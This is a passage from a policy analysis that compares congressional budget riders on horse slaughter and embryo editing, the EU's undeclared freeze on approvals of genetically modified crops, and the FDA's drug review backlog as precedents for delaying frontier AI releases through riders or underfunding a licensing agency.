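Five months later Congress let the rider lapse. The House had kept it in its agriculture bill for 2012, as the Congressional Research Service's *Horse Slaughter Prevention Bills and Issues* records, but the final law left it out. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Detailed Discussion of Horse Slaughter for Human Consumption* dates the lapse to 18 November 2011 and says the lapse revived interest in horse slaughter.

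Companies in New Mexico and Missouri prepared to open plants, and opponents sued again. In August 2013 a federal judge temporarily blocked the inspections because the department had once more skipped an environmental review. That autumn the same court ruled for the department. Food Safety News' *Judge Ruling Favors USDA Providing Horse Slaughter Inspections* (2013) reports that the judge found the department had no discretion to refuse, because by law the Secretary of Agriculture "shall provide" inspectors. The department therefore did not need an environmental review, which is required only for decisions an agency is free to make. It had lost with a similar argument in 2007, partly because Congress had defunded the inspections it said it had to provide.

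An appeals court then blocked the plants again while it considered the case, as Food Safety News' *10th Circuit Grants Temporary Injunction in Horse Case* (2013) describes. Congress restored the rider in January 2014, before any plant had slaughtered a horse. Lawsuits and preparation had taken up the two years without the rider. A lapse in an AI rider could damage the strategy more, because a developer with a finished model would need only the agency's approval to release it.

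In April 2026 House members asked the appropriations subcommittee to continue the rider for 2027, in a letter published by Rep. Buchanan's office (2026).

### Why the horses could cross the border

Exporting a horse for slaughter was legal before the rider and remained legal in 2026. Canada and Mexico already had slaughterhouses, and about 33,000 American horses went there in 2006, while the domestic plants were still open. Dealers only had to send more animals along existing routes. Most people who ate the meat were overseas, so the industry did not lose its customers when the slaughter moved.

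The border checks were weak too. In 2010 the federal programme that oversaw the transport of slaughter horses had a budget of about $204,000 and two staff, only one of whom inspected shipments. California has banned sending horses out of the state for human food since 1998, but officials there told GAO that the ban was hard to enforce. If an owner sells a horse at an auction in Texas, prosecutors have to show that the owner knew, or should have known, that the buyer wanted it for meat.

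Foreign buyers had more control over the trade than Congress did. In 2010 the European Union began refusing meat from horses treated with certain drugs, and GAO expected further European rules to affect exports. By the early 2020s exports for slaughter had fallen well below the 2010 level. The rider probably did not cause that decline, since it had not prevented the earlier rise.

A rider would probably push less activity abroad if the customers were mostly American, or if the work depended on people and equipment that are hard to move. Frontier AI may fit that description better than horse slaughter, since the horse trade needed only a truck and a buyer across the border.

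## Embryo editing: a budget rider that stops American trials

Since December 2015 Congress has used a budget rider to keep American doctors from starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. The rider bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for such trials. Embryo editing resembles frontier AI more closely than guns or horse meat do, because it is a new technology that only a few organisations can develop and that needs approval before anyone uses it on patients.

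### An application that never arrives

Scientists edit embryos during in vitro fertilization (IVF). They inject an egg or a very early embryo with a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts or rewrites DNA at a chosen point. If the edit works, it reaches every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Approved gene therapies alter only cells that patients do not pass on, such as blood cells.

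The FDA claimed authority over this kind of work in 2001, after fertility clinics reported injecting material from younger women's eggs into older women's. Anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an altered embryo must file an investigational new drug application, as a drug company does before testing a new medicine in people. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* argues that this requirement immediately made further research unaffordable for IVF clinics.

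Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an application to test a new drug takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a hold. A rider that only forbade spending on reviews could therefore have backfired by making the trial legal after 30 days, because the FDA might have been unable to pay staff to order a hold.

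Congress prevented this with the rider, which applies to any trial that uses a human embryo "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". According to the text printed by ERLC (2024), the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received" by the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA. The permission to run the trial "may not go into effect". The 30-day period therefore never begins.

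This wording also closes gaps that weakened the other two riders. The Justice Department got around the gun rider by moving the work to a different office, and the Agriculture Department at first let slaughterhouses pay for their own inspections. Neither method would help an embryo-editing company, because its application is treated as not received no matter which office in the department opens it or who pays. Fees might otherwise have been a tempting way around the rider, since they made up about 44 percent of the FDA's proposed 2020 budget, based on figures in Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

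Blocking releases under an AI law with a deadline would require similar wording. Cutting the budget of the safety board in the Warner–Schatz bill, for example, would not stop the 45-day countdown to a model's release. A clause that treated the model as never submitted would stop the countdown, but it would obviously not be an ordinary spending cut.

### Passed without debate, then restored

In 2015 Chinese scientists used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have survived to birth. That June the House of Representatives put the ban into its FDA spending bill. The bill also directed the FDA to have a committee that included religious experts review a forthcoming study of embryos with three genetic parents (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). The FDA had commissioned that study from the Institute of Medicine, a body of expert advisers.

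Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, introduced the rider, which became law on 18 December as part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill. President Obama had to sign the bill or face a government shutdown, according to Business Insider's *Congress just put a massive roadblock*. The Charlotte Lozier Institute welcomed the rider in *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* as the only new anti-abortion measure in the bill. Some Democrats later complained that Congress had passed the rider without debate.

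The ban also covered mitochondrial replacement, which involves no gene editing. The technique moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. It can prevent some severe inherited diseases. Because mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, the child has DNA from three people.

Less than seven weeks after the rider became law, the Institute of Medicine's panel backed cautious trials of mitochondrial replacement. The FDA had asked for this advice but could no longer act on it. Scientists at Oregon Health and Science University had already sought permission for a trial, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. One of them, Shoukhrat Mitalipov, said the future seemed "very hazy compared to a few months ago". *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy*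 criticises the panel for calling the technique a "heritable genetic modification", the phrase Congress used in the rider, even though the panel thought the technique differed in kind from editing nuclear DNA.

Opponents of the rider had their best chance in May 2019. Democrats controlled the House, and an appropriations subcommittee left the rider out of its draft bill, according to Science's *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019). But six months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and the rider's supporters in Congress cited his experiment as the kind of thing the ban prevented. The rider had no force in China, where he did the work and where a court later sent him to prison.

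On 4 June the full committee restored the rider by voice vote. Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* reports that the committee's Democratic chair, Nita Lowey, "reluctantly supported" it. Sanford Bishop, whose subcommittee had dropped the rider, wanted Congress to discuss mitochondrial replacement but said that an appropriations meeting was "not that place". Several Democrats asked other committees to study the technique, according to BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019). Members who disliked setting this policy in a spending bill were also unwilling to use one to reverse it, which favored keeping the existing rider.

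Congress has kept renewing the rider, and the 2027 spending bill contains it again, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

### Who wants the ban, and who wants a different one

The rider has support well beyond the anti-abortion movement. Marcy Darnovsky led the Center for Genetics and Society, a progressive group that opposes heritable editing. In *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (2019), she defended the rider because it brings US law closer to that of most other developed countries. She also objected to Congress dropping it quietly. Democrats had made a similar objection to how Congress adopted it.

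Not all critics of the rider want edited babies. Before the 2019 vote, some scientists asked Congress to keep the ban on editing embryos' DNA but allow mitochondrial replacement. Others wanted the FDA to judge applications as it judges other experimental treatments, which would still have let it refuse them. A scientist could support a moratorium but dislike this one, because the rider doesn't set a standard for when editing would be safe enough or make anyone responsible for determining whether it is.

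Two critics, Eli Adashi and Glenn Cohen, proposed permitting mitochondrial replacement under stricter rules. According to Medical Xpress (2018), they wanted congressional hearings, close FDA supervision, licences for individual clinics and long-term monitoring of the children and their descendants, all of which would need a working regulator.

Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, credits the rider with buying time for public discussion. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), he said it had "held a line", but he thought the discussions had a long way to go and that scientists were losing interest in them. Advocates of slower AI often want time for safety research or new institutions, and a rider would not by itself produce either.

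### The birth in Mexico

In September 2016 news came out that John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, had used mitochondrial replacement to help a couple of Jordanian origin have a son. The mother carried genes for Leigh syndrome, a disorder that had killed her first two children. Fortune (2016) reported that the American team had done the procedure in Mexico because the United States did not authorise it. Zhang had made the embryos in New York and shipped one to Mexico, where doctors transferred it to the mother's uterus.

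The rider cannot have caused the team's move to Mexico. The boy was born in April 2016, so the pregnancy began in the summer of 2015, months before the rider became law. The FDA already required permission for such a procedure, and the team avoided that requirement by going to Mexico. This is evidence that licensing can push an activity abroad even when the agency still has money to review applications.

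Zhang later asked the FDA to let him run a trial, and the agency turned him down. He promised not to use the technique again without permission but went on advertising it, including to older women who carried no dangerous mutation. In August 2017, the FDA told him to stop and said that exporting such embryos also broke the rules, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. Zhang took down his company's website and said he would comply.

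### What a ban without review prevents

Critics argue that the rider prevents oversight as well as trials. NWPB's *U.S. House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies* quotes one who complained that the FDA could not supervise trials and that desperate families were going to countries with weaker rules.

Zhang's case shows that the objection is only partly right. The FDA kept its power to punish unauthorised use, as its *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* points out, and Zhang gave way. But the agency can do little about foreign clinics. By November 2026, the medical news site STAT had found clinics in poorly regulated countries routinely selling mitochondrial replacement. Nature found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas advertising it to raise the success rate of IVF for people without mitochondrial disease, though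 no rigorous trial had proved that this works. Nobody knows how much of this trade the rider caused, since the clinics also serve patients from other countries and American doctors would have needed FDA permission anyway.

Britain, by contrast, permits mitochondrial replacement under rules Parliament approved in 2015. In July 2025 a Newcastle clinic reported that eight babies had been born through the procedure (Center for Genetics and Society, *Three-person IVF births in the UK*, 2025). Their long-term health is still uncertain. Americans can read the British results, but the rider has left them relying on a small foreign programme for evidence they might have helped to collect.

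The loss is greater for infertility treatment, where the evidence conflicts. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women*, results presented at a 2019 conference suggested that mitochondrial replacement did not help older women. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (Macintosh, 2026) cites more recent studies in which the technique helped women with poor-quality eggs and repeated IVF failures. The rider forbids American trials, which could help settle the question if they were well run.

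Laboratory research on embryo editing can continue. Federal law bars government money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private money can pay for it in states that allow it, as *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* explains. Researchers at Columbia University and a genetic-testing company have reported efficient and precise editing in human embryos with a newer method that does not cut through both strands of DNA.

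Such experiments cannot show whether a child would be healthy. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells to check. Still, the rider has let scientists improve the technology while forbidding them to use it in a pregnancy. An AI rider that blocked only the release of new models would likewise let developers keep training stronger models and using them internally.

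### Companies looking for another country

For most of the time the rider has been in force, no company openly planned to make gene-edited babies. NPR (2025) reported in August that a company founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie was the first to announce such plans. The company, later called Manhattan Genomics, lobbied to revise the rider. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which said it would operate only in the United States. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells in New York by September.

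*Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, November 2025) reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had been searching abroad for places that allow embryo editing. Long said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the United Arab Emirates was one possibility. The reporters also heard that executives had found a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research showed that the method was safe.

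Others have discussed going abroad too. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. Bootstrap Bio, another start-up, considered gene-editing trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, but in adults rather than embryos.

This is weaker evidence of displacement than the horse trade. GAO could count horses crossing the border, whereas the embryo companies had only discussed moving and looked at possible locations. They could move easily, since a clinic needs little equipment and Zhang had already shown that embryos can be transported. But a frontier AI developer depends on enormous data centres, which are much harder to relocate.

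### Why the ban has been easy to keep

Few people lose much because of the embryo rider. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without it. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described in Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involved parents who would almost certainly pass the disorder to every embryo. The industry is also tiny. Preventive has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025), or 0.3 percent of the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for the largest AI developers. Frontier AI developers already have products to sell and could spend far more fighting a rider.

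Public unease also helps keep the ban in place, though people's answers depend on what they are asked. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Leading scientists have also said for years that edited pregnancies are not yet safe enough to attempt.

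Even so, Peter Marks, then head of the FDA centre that regulates gene therapies, said the United States might have to revisit the ban if other countries allowed embryo editing, according to Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*. Some people worried that the country would lose its lead in the life sciences. An AI rider would face the same argument from the start, because American AI developers already compete with Chinese ones.

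## Genetically modified crops in Europe: an undeclared freeze on approvals

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998 and resumed in 2004, but it never enacted a moratorium. Congress, by contrast, published its riders on gun rights, horse meat and edited embryos, so anyone could read what it had forbidden. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the EU's lawyers denied that approvals had ever stopped.

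Approvals stalled because national governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, failed to take the remaining steps after scientists had reviewed many of the crops and found no likely harm. Lack of money was not the cause. The case therefore helps to show whether officials can delay a technology without admitting it, as advocates of underfunding an AI licensing agency might try to do.

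### Where applications stopped

Scientists give GM crops new DNA, often so that the plants resist insects or survive a weedkiller. Under a 1990 law, Directive 90/220, a company needed approval to sell such a crop in the EU. It applied to one national government, which assessed the crop. If the assessment was favourable, the Commission sent it to the other governments, and if none objected, the first government approved the crop.

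An objection moved the decision to the EU level. The Commission asked a scientific committee for an opinion and then put a draft approval to a committee of national officials. Larger countries had more votes, and approval needed 62 of the 87 votes. If the officials did not approve the draft, it went to the Council, where national ministers vote. If the ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission had to adopt the draft itself.

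That last rule should have prevented a deadlock. The five governments that led the freeze had 30 votes between them, enough to stop the ministers from approving a crop but far too few to make them reject it. Unless many other governments joined the five in voting against a crop, the Commission could have sent the proposal to the ministers, waited three months and approved the crop itself. Canada later accused the Commission of failing to send proposals to the ministers.

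In its opening brief, *First U.S. Submission* (2004), the Office of the US Trade Representative counted 27 delayed applications. Eighteen had begun under Directive 90/220. Nine of these were stuck at the Commission, one for more than six years, although the national assessors and the EU's scientific committee had supported all nine. The other nine were stuck with national governments. Five more applications, under a separate law on new foods, had also stalled at the Commission.

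Those finished reviews later made the delay hard to defend. An AI agency without testers would produce no such reviews, so a developer would find it harder to show that its model was safe and that only politics was delaying approval.

The freeze did not keep all GM products off the market. Thirteen GM foods reached the market between 1998 and 2004 through a simplified procedure that required no vote and applied to products similar to existing foods. Crops that the EU had approved before the freeze, including a widely grown American soybean, also stayed on the market. A freeze on new AI licences could likewise leave existing models on sale.

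### The declarations of June 1999

EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999 to revise the directive. France and Greece asked for a moratorium, and the others refused. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) still predicted that the ministers' agreement would stop approvals until a new law was ready, probably not before 2002. The EU had approved its last GM food crop in April 1998 and two GM carnations in October of that year.

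Twelve of the fifteen governments then set out their plans in two statements, reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would "take steps to have any new authorisations" suspended until the EU adopted rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said instead that they would authorise no GM product until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. Few products of any kind could meet that standard if officials applied it literally.

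The British government did not join, and its environment minister, Michael Meacher, told Parliament that Britain and several other countries doubted that a moratorium was legally justified, as Hansard (1999) records. France had also worried about the law and, according to The Independent, wanted a declaration that would protect governments from legal challenge. A Commission spokesman told the newspaper that the declaration would only describe current practice, since there was not a large enough majority to approve new products.

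The Commission publicly opposed the freeze. In 1999 it said a general suspension was impractical because it had a "clear legal obligation" to follow the directive's procedures, BioWorld reported. A year later the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, called the moratorium "illegal and unjustified", as quoted in the US Trade Representative's *The EU Ban On Agricultural Biotech Products is Illegal* (2003). But the Commission did not use its power to break the deadlock.

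Meanwhile the governments added conditions, according to the American account in USTR's *Timeline for WTO Case on Biotechnology* (2006). In June 2000 the French environment minister, Dominique Voynet, said that the EU also needed a scheme to make companies liable for damage. The Commission proposed the labelling and tracing rules in July 2001 and told the United States that approvals would resume within weeks. That October, eight governments insisted that the rules be in force before approvals resumed. The revised directive took effect in October 2002. Wallström said that day that some governments would "try to move the goal posts", and two months later Denmark wanted to wait for a liability law as well.

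The timeline comes from one side of a lawsuit, but other reports support its main point. BioWorld reported that ministers meeting in Paris had added liability to their demands, and Times Higher Education (2003) reported that governments were still divided in March 2003 over whether approvals had to wait for the labelling laws.

### How the WTO panel inferred a freeze

The three countries began their WTO complaints in May 2003. In its first written submission, the EU, which appeared as the European Communities, its legal name at the time, denied that there was or ever had been any suspension (European Communities, 2004). It could have defended the freeze as a reasonable precaution.

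The lawyers said that no EU body had adopted a moratorium, even informally. They said that officials had handled each application separately, and that delays that might look like a standstill to an outsider came from requests for more information about risks. They dismissed remarks by commissioners and ministers as loose descriptions, and argued that even a proven pattern of stalling would not count as a "measure", the only thing a government can challenge at the WTO.

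Canada replied that it could not identify a formal act because the EU had never adopted or published one. It argued that the EU should not be able to use its own lack of transparency "as a shield", according to the panel's report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006). The United States produced a French government web page explaining what the de facto moratorium on GM products was, according to USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement at the Second Meeting* (2005). It also had Commission papers from 2000 and 2001 that referred to a "standstill" and a "de facto moratorium".

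The panel combined three kinds of evidence. The first was the lack of approvals for nearly five years, which could have had innocent causes. The second was what officials had said at the time, above all the June 1999 declaration, in which five governments said what they intended to do and why. The third was the history of individual applications, which showed whether governments and the Commission had acted consistently with a freeze. The EU was right that some applications had moved forward, but this did little to help its case, because officials can let an application pass the early stages and still withhold final approval.

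On this evidence the panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999, the month of the declarations, to August 2003. The complainants had dated the freeze from October 1998. The panel did not have to decide exactly who was responsible. According to the case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, it attributed the freeze to actions or omissions by the five governments "and/or" the Commission.

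The EU's denial was especially weak because so many people had discussed the freeze openly. BioCentury's *WTO finds against EU on GMOs* reports that even during the case, the Commission said in a paper that it had ended its moratorium in 2004. A few appropriators who quietly kept an AI agency short of staff would leave less evidence, though they would probably leave some if they coordinated with allies over several years.

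### What counts as undue delay

The complainants won under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement), which requires governments to carry out and complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". The agreement sets no fixed time limit. The panel took the phrase to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, so whether a delay was lawful could depend more on the reason for it than on its length.

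The panel decided that neither gaps in the old rules nor unsettled science could justify the freeze. A cautious government could refuse a crop or approve it with conditions, but it had to reach a decision. The panel did not have to say whether a shortage of reviewers would justify delay, or whether the answer would change if a government had created the shortage on purpose. American courts are fairly tolerant of real shortages, as the generic-drug case *Barr* showed.

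In September 2006 the panel ruled that the freeze had caused undue delay and that the EU had also unduly delayed 24 of the 27 individual products. It did not examine whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale, as the blog post *From 800 pages to 1* (2006) noted when the interim report appeared.

The EU benefited from never having declared a ban, because the panel treated the freeze as a decision about procedure and so did not ask whether scientific evidence supported it. Several governments had also openly banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. Those bans had to meet the scientific test, and all of them failed. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, criticises the panel for treating what amounted to a marketing ban as a mere delay.

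The ruling came more than three years after the complaint and gave the companies no compensation. The EU then negotiated extra time to comply. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate with trade restrictions, but both sides suspended the arbitration a month later. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the dispute as pending. An AI developer facing a similar freeze could not bring a WTO case, because only governments can.

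### How the freeze ended and what it cost

On 19 May 2004, two days after its lawyers filed their denial, the Commission approved a GM sweet corn for import. The ministers had deadlocked, so the Commission used the three-month rule, which had been available throughout. It later approved many more products this way. By December 2010 the EU had authorised 34 products since the panel's creation, according to the WTO's *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2010), though the United States was still complaining about delays.

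American corn growers lost most of their European market. In the three years before the freeze, the United States sold the EU about $300 million of corn a year, and sales then fell to less than a tenth of that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The EU had approved some GM corn, but American farmers also grew unapproved varieties. Separating the varieties was so difficult that exporting any corn to the EU became impractical, according to a later version of the report (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

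GM farming grew quickly elsewhere. By 2002 farmers in 16 countries were planting 58.7 million hectares of GM crops, and in 2003 the United States had 63 percent of the world total. American farmers had adopted GM crops before the freeze, which mostly kept European farmers from following them. In the horse trade, by contrast, dealers sent the same animals across a border.

The effect on research is harder to separate from Europe's general hostility to GM food. Companies ran far fewer field trials in Europe after the late 1990s. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe. Approvals had resumed in 2004, but almost all were for imports. The 27 delayed applications had included one for a BASF potato bred for industrial starch. The EU received it in 1996 and approved the potato for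 planting in 2010, but a court annulled the approval in 2013.

The Commission could approve a crop over governments' objections, but it struggled to make them accept it. Ministers rejected all eight of its proposals to lift national bans, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs*. The Commission then tried to let each country decide for itself. France, Germany, Britain and Belgium resisted this in 2012, according to Greens/EFA's *Letter to Commissioner Dalli* (2012), but a 2015 law allowed governments to ban farmers from planting an approved crop without showing it was dangerous. Nineteen of the 28 member states used the law for all or part of their territory. In recent years European farmers have grown only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, mostly in Spain.

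### Did the delay produce better rules?

Defenders of the freeze can point to the laws the EU passed during it. The revised directive limited approvals to ten years and required monitoring after a crop went on sale. It also set clear timetables for decisions, which the British government expected to help companies plan their investments, according to Hansard. In 2003 the EU added regulations on labelling and tracing, which the five governments had set as a condition for resuming approvals.

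The new rules also changed some votes. The EU's 2004 brief noted that two of the five governments had just supported a GM maize in committee. But most of the opposition remained, as the later national bans showed. Better labels gave governments that were uneasy about GM farming itself little reason to drop their objections.

It is hard to say whether the freeze made the public more distrustful, because ministers gave low public confidence as a reason for it in 1999, so much of the distrust came first. The freeze more clearly damaged relations with the United States. Governments that deny a freeze cannot easily negotiate over when it will end. Times Higher Education's *World Trade Organization Biotech Decision Expected Soon, U.S. Says* reports that American officials said they had put off a WTO case for years because the EU kept assuring them that approvals would soon resume.

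The freeze probably sped up the labelling laws, because new approvals depended on them. But the EU was already revising the directive in June 1999, and an openly adopted moratorium with an end date could have applied the same pressure. It would also have made it harder for governments to keep adding conditions.

### Gene-edited plants in 2026

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 directive covered plants made with newer gene-editing tools, even when breeders made only small changes that could have occurred naturally. This created a new delay, because companies had to go through the full GM procedure for crops that several other countries treated as ordinary plants.

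On 17 June 2026 the EU relaxed this requirement by adopting Regulation 2026/1388. The law divides gene-edited plants into two groups, as the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains. Once officials verify that a plant has only a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, they will treat it like a conventional plant. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and approval. The rules will apply two years after the law enters into force.

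ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that thirty farming and food organisations welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation. Opponents said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and plant breeders, according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that disputes over patents continue and that the EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals. At Parliament's request, the easier route also excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the traits of most of the crops that the EU held up after 1998.

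## Drug review at the FDA: how thin funding made a queue and industry fees shortened it

The Food and Drug Administration kept reviewing new drugs throughout the 1980s, but it had too few staff to keep up, and a typical approval took about two years or more. This makes drug review the closest precedent for the thin-funding version of the strategy, because in the other cases Congress's riders stopped whole classes of approval and European officials held up crops that scientists had already reviewed. The worst of the delay ended in the 1990s, after drug companies agreed to pay for more reviewers.

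### Why a small shortage can cause a long wait

The illustrative figures below assume an AI agency that receives 30 applications a year. They use the same simple queue model as before, with one review team, random arrivals and random review times. The average time to a decision is 1/(μ − λ) years, where μ is the number of reviews the team can complete in a year and λ is the number of applications it receives in a year. Multiplying that time by λ gives the average number of applications pending at the agency.

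| Reviews the team could finish in a year | Share of time the team is idle | Average number of applications at the agency | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 17% | 5 | 2 months |
| 32 | 6% | 15 | 6 months |
| 31 | 3% | 30 | 1 year |
| 24 | none | grows by 6 a year | keeps growing |

With capacity for only 24 reviews a year, the team has 12 applications waiting after two years, so a new applicant waits about six months for its review to begin.

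If an agency receives 30 applications a year and each reviewer can finish four, nine reviewers would take an average of two months to decide an application. Losing one reviewer would triple the average to six months. Losing another would leave the agency two reviews short every year, so the wait would keep growing. Congress would also have to set the budget before knowing how many developers would file.

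These averages also take a long time to appear. An agency with capacity for 31 reviews that opened with no backlog would take decades to reach a one-year wait. If applications exceed capacity, a long delay develops much sooner, but it has no upper limit.

Developers would also adapt. They could put several models into one application. If this cut their applications from 30 a year to 20 without making each one slower to review, an agency with capacity for 24 would take three months on average to decide each one, instead of falling further behind every year.

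AI developers could also drop models that were not worth the wait, as drug companies may do with drugs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, reports that each extra two and a half months of review is associated with about one fewer drug in development for the same disease. Longer reviews may not be the cause, since a difficult disease could lead to both slow reviews and a lack of new drugs.

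### How the drug backlog built up

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. Congress changed the law in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, and companies have had to wait for approval ever since. The 1962 law gave the agency 180 days to review an application, but nothing in the law forced it to meet that limit. Olson (2002) notes in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the agency seldom if ever did.

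GAO studied 132 drug applications that companies had filed in 1975. By May 1979 the FDA had approved 69 of them, only one within six months. Approval took about 20 months on average, and the companies were responsible for only three of those months.

The FDA then lost staff while its work grew. The agency, which also regulates food and medical devices, had 7.5 percent fewer employees in 1989 than in 1980, according to GAO's *FDA Resources* (1989). Some offices were so cramped that staff could not fully open the doors. The agency estimated that it needed more than 2,000 extra positions, but its records were too inconsistent to prove the need. Meanwhile, drug companies were spending more on research and introducing more products. One assessment, reported by the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, was that the FDA would need about twice as many employees by 1997 to keep pace.

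In 1987 the median time from application to approval was 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008).

Much of the pressure on the FDA's budget came from the federal deficit. According to *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history by Woodcock and Junod published by the FDA, the Reagan administration regularly proposed, from 1985, replacing part of the agency's appropriation with fees from companies. Congress refused the fees every year and restored the money, sometimes so late that the agency had already sent staff letters about possible layoffs. The White House wanted to save money and Congress wanted taxpayers to fund the reviews, so the underfunding behind the drug backlog was accidental.

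The FDA also managed its reviews badly. A division could take years to start on an application, then set it aside for months while another group finished its part. Companies took advantage of the delay by filing early, leaving blank pages for the results of unfinished studies so they could hold a place in the queue while they did the work. A disorganized application could take six or seven years.

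An AI developer could likewise apply for a licence before it finished training a model. Part of the wait would then overlap with work it had to do anyway, so a long queue would delay the model's release by less than the official waiting time.

### Why drug companies agreed to pay

The FDA had resisted fees since the 1950s. Its officials argued that drug review protected the public, so the public should pay for it. They also worried that companies would gain influence over an agency that depended on their money. The FDA proposed fees in 1985, in what its commissioner later called "a moment of desperation". Companies objected to a "tax on innovation", and complained mainly that the money would go towards the federal debt instead of hiring reviewers.

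An internal FDA study from 1983 suggests that the case for fees also depends on what happens when the agency does not respond in time. Senior officials in the medical devices centre opposed charging for some of the centre's paperwork because a company could go ahead if the agency did not respond within a set period. Applicants have much less reason to pay for a review if they can sell the product without one.

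By the late 1980s, patients were also pressing for faster decisions. AIDS activists carried tombstones and pretended to be dead outside the FDA's headquarters. Their protests helped persuade officials that slow approvals, like careless ones, could lead to deaths.

Drug companies had a simpler reason to change their minds, since faster reviews could save them more than the fees cost. The FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million, while the first application fee, in 1993, was about $100,000. Application fees were meant to supply only a third of the revenue, and yearly fees on factories and products would supply the rest. Even counting all three fees, manufacturers would break even if the programme shortened each review by roughly a day.

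Gerald Mossinghoff, the president of the drug makers' trade association, had come from the Patent Office, which ran entirely on applicants' fees. According to Woodcock and Junod, his association offered its support on the condition that Congress add the fees to the FDA's existing budget, reserve them for drug review and keep them reasonable, and that both Congress and the agency commit to long-term reform. Senator Edward Kennedy had opposed fees because he feared they would make the FDA beholden to the industry, but he came to see slow approvals as harmful and helped get the bill through Congress.

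The resulting Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 protected the FDA's appropriation with conditions known as triggers. The agency could collect fees only if Congress kept funding both drug review and the FDA as a whole at or above their earlier levels, adjusted for inflation. In return for the fees, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would review 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications within six.

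### What the fees bought

Between 1993 and 2001 the FDA spent $825 million in fees on reviewing drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines). It increased the staff assigned to those reviews from about 1,300 to 2,300, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). Olson gives a smaller increase, from 1,408 to 1,780 between 1992 and 2000, but counts only employees of the FDA's drug centre.

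The table combines GAO's spending figures for budget years with the Congressional Research Service's approval times for calendar years. Priority drugs are those the FDA expects to be significantly better than existing treatments.

| Year | Fees spent on review ($ million) | Appropriations spent on review ($ million) | Median approval time, standard drugs (months) | Median approval time, priority drugs (months) |
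|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 9 | 127 | 26.9 | 20.5 |
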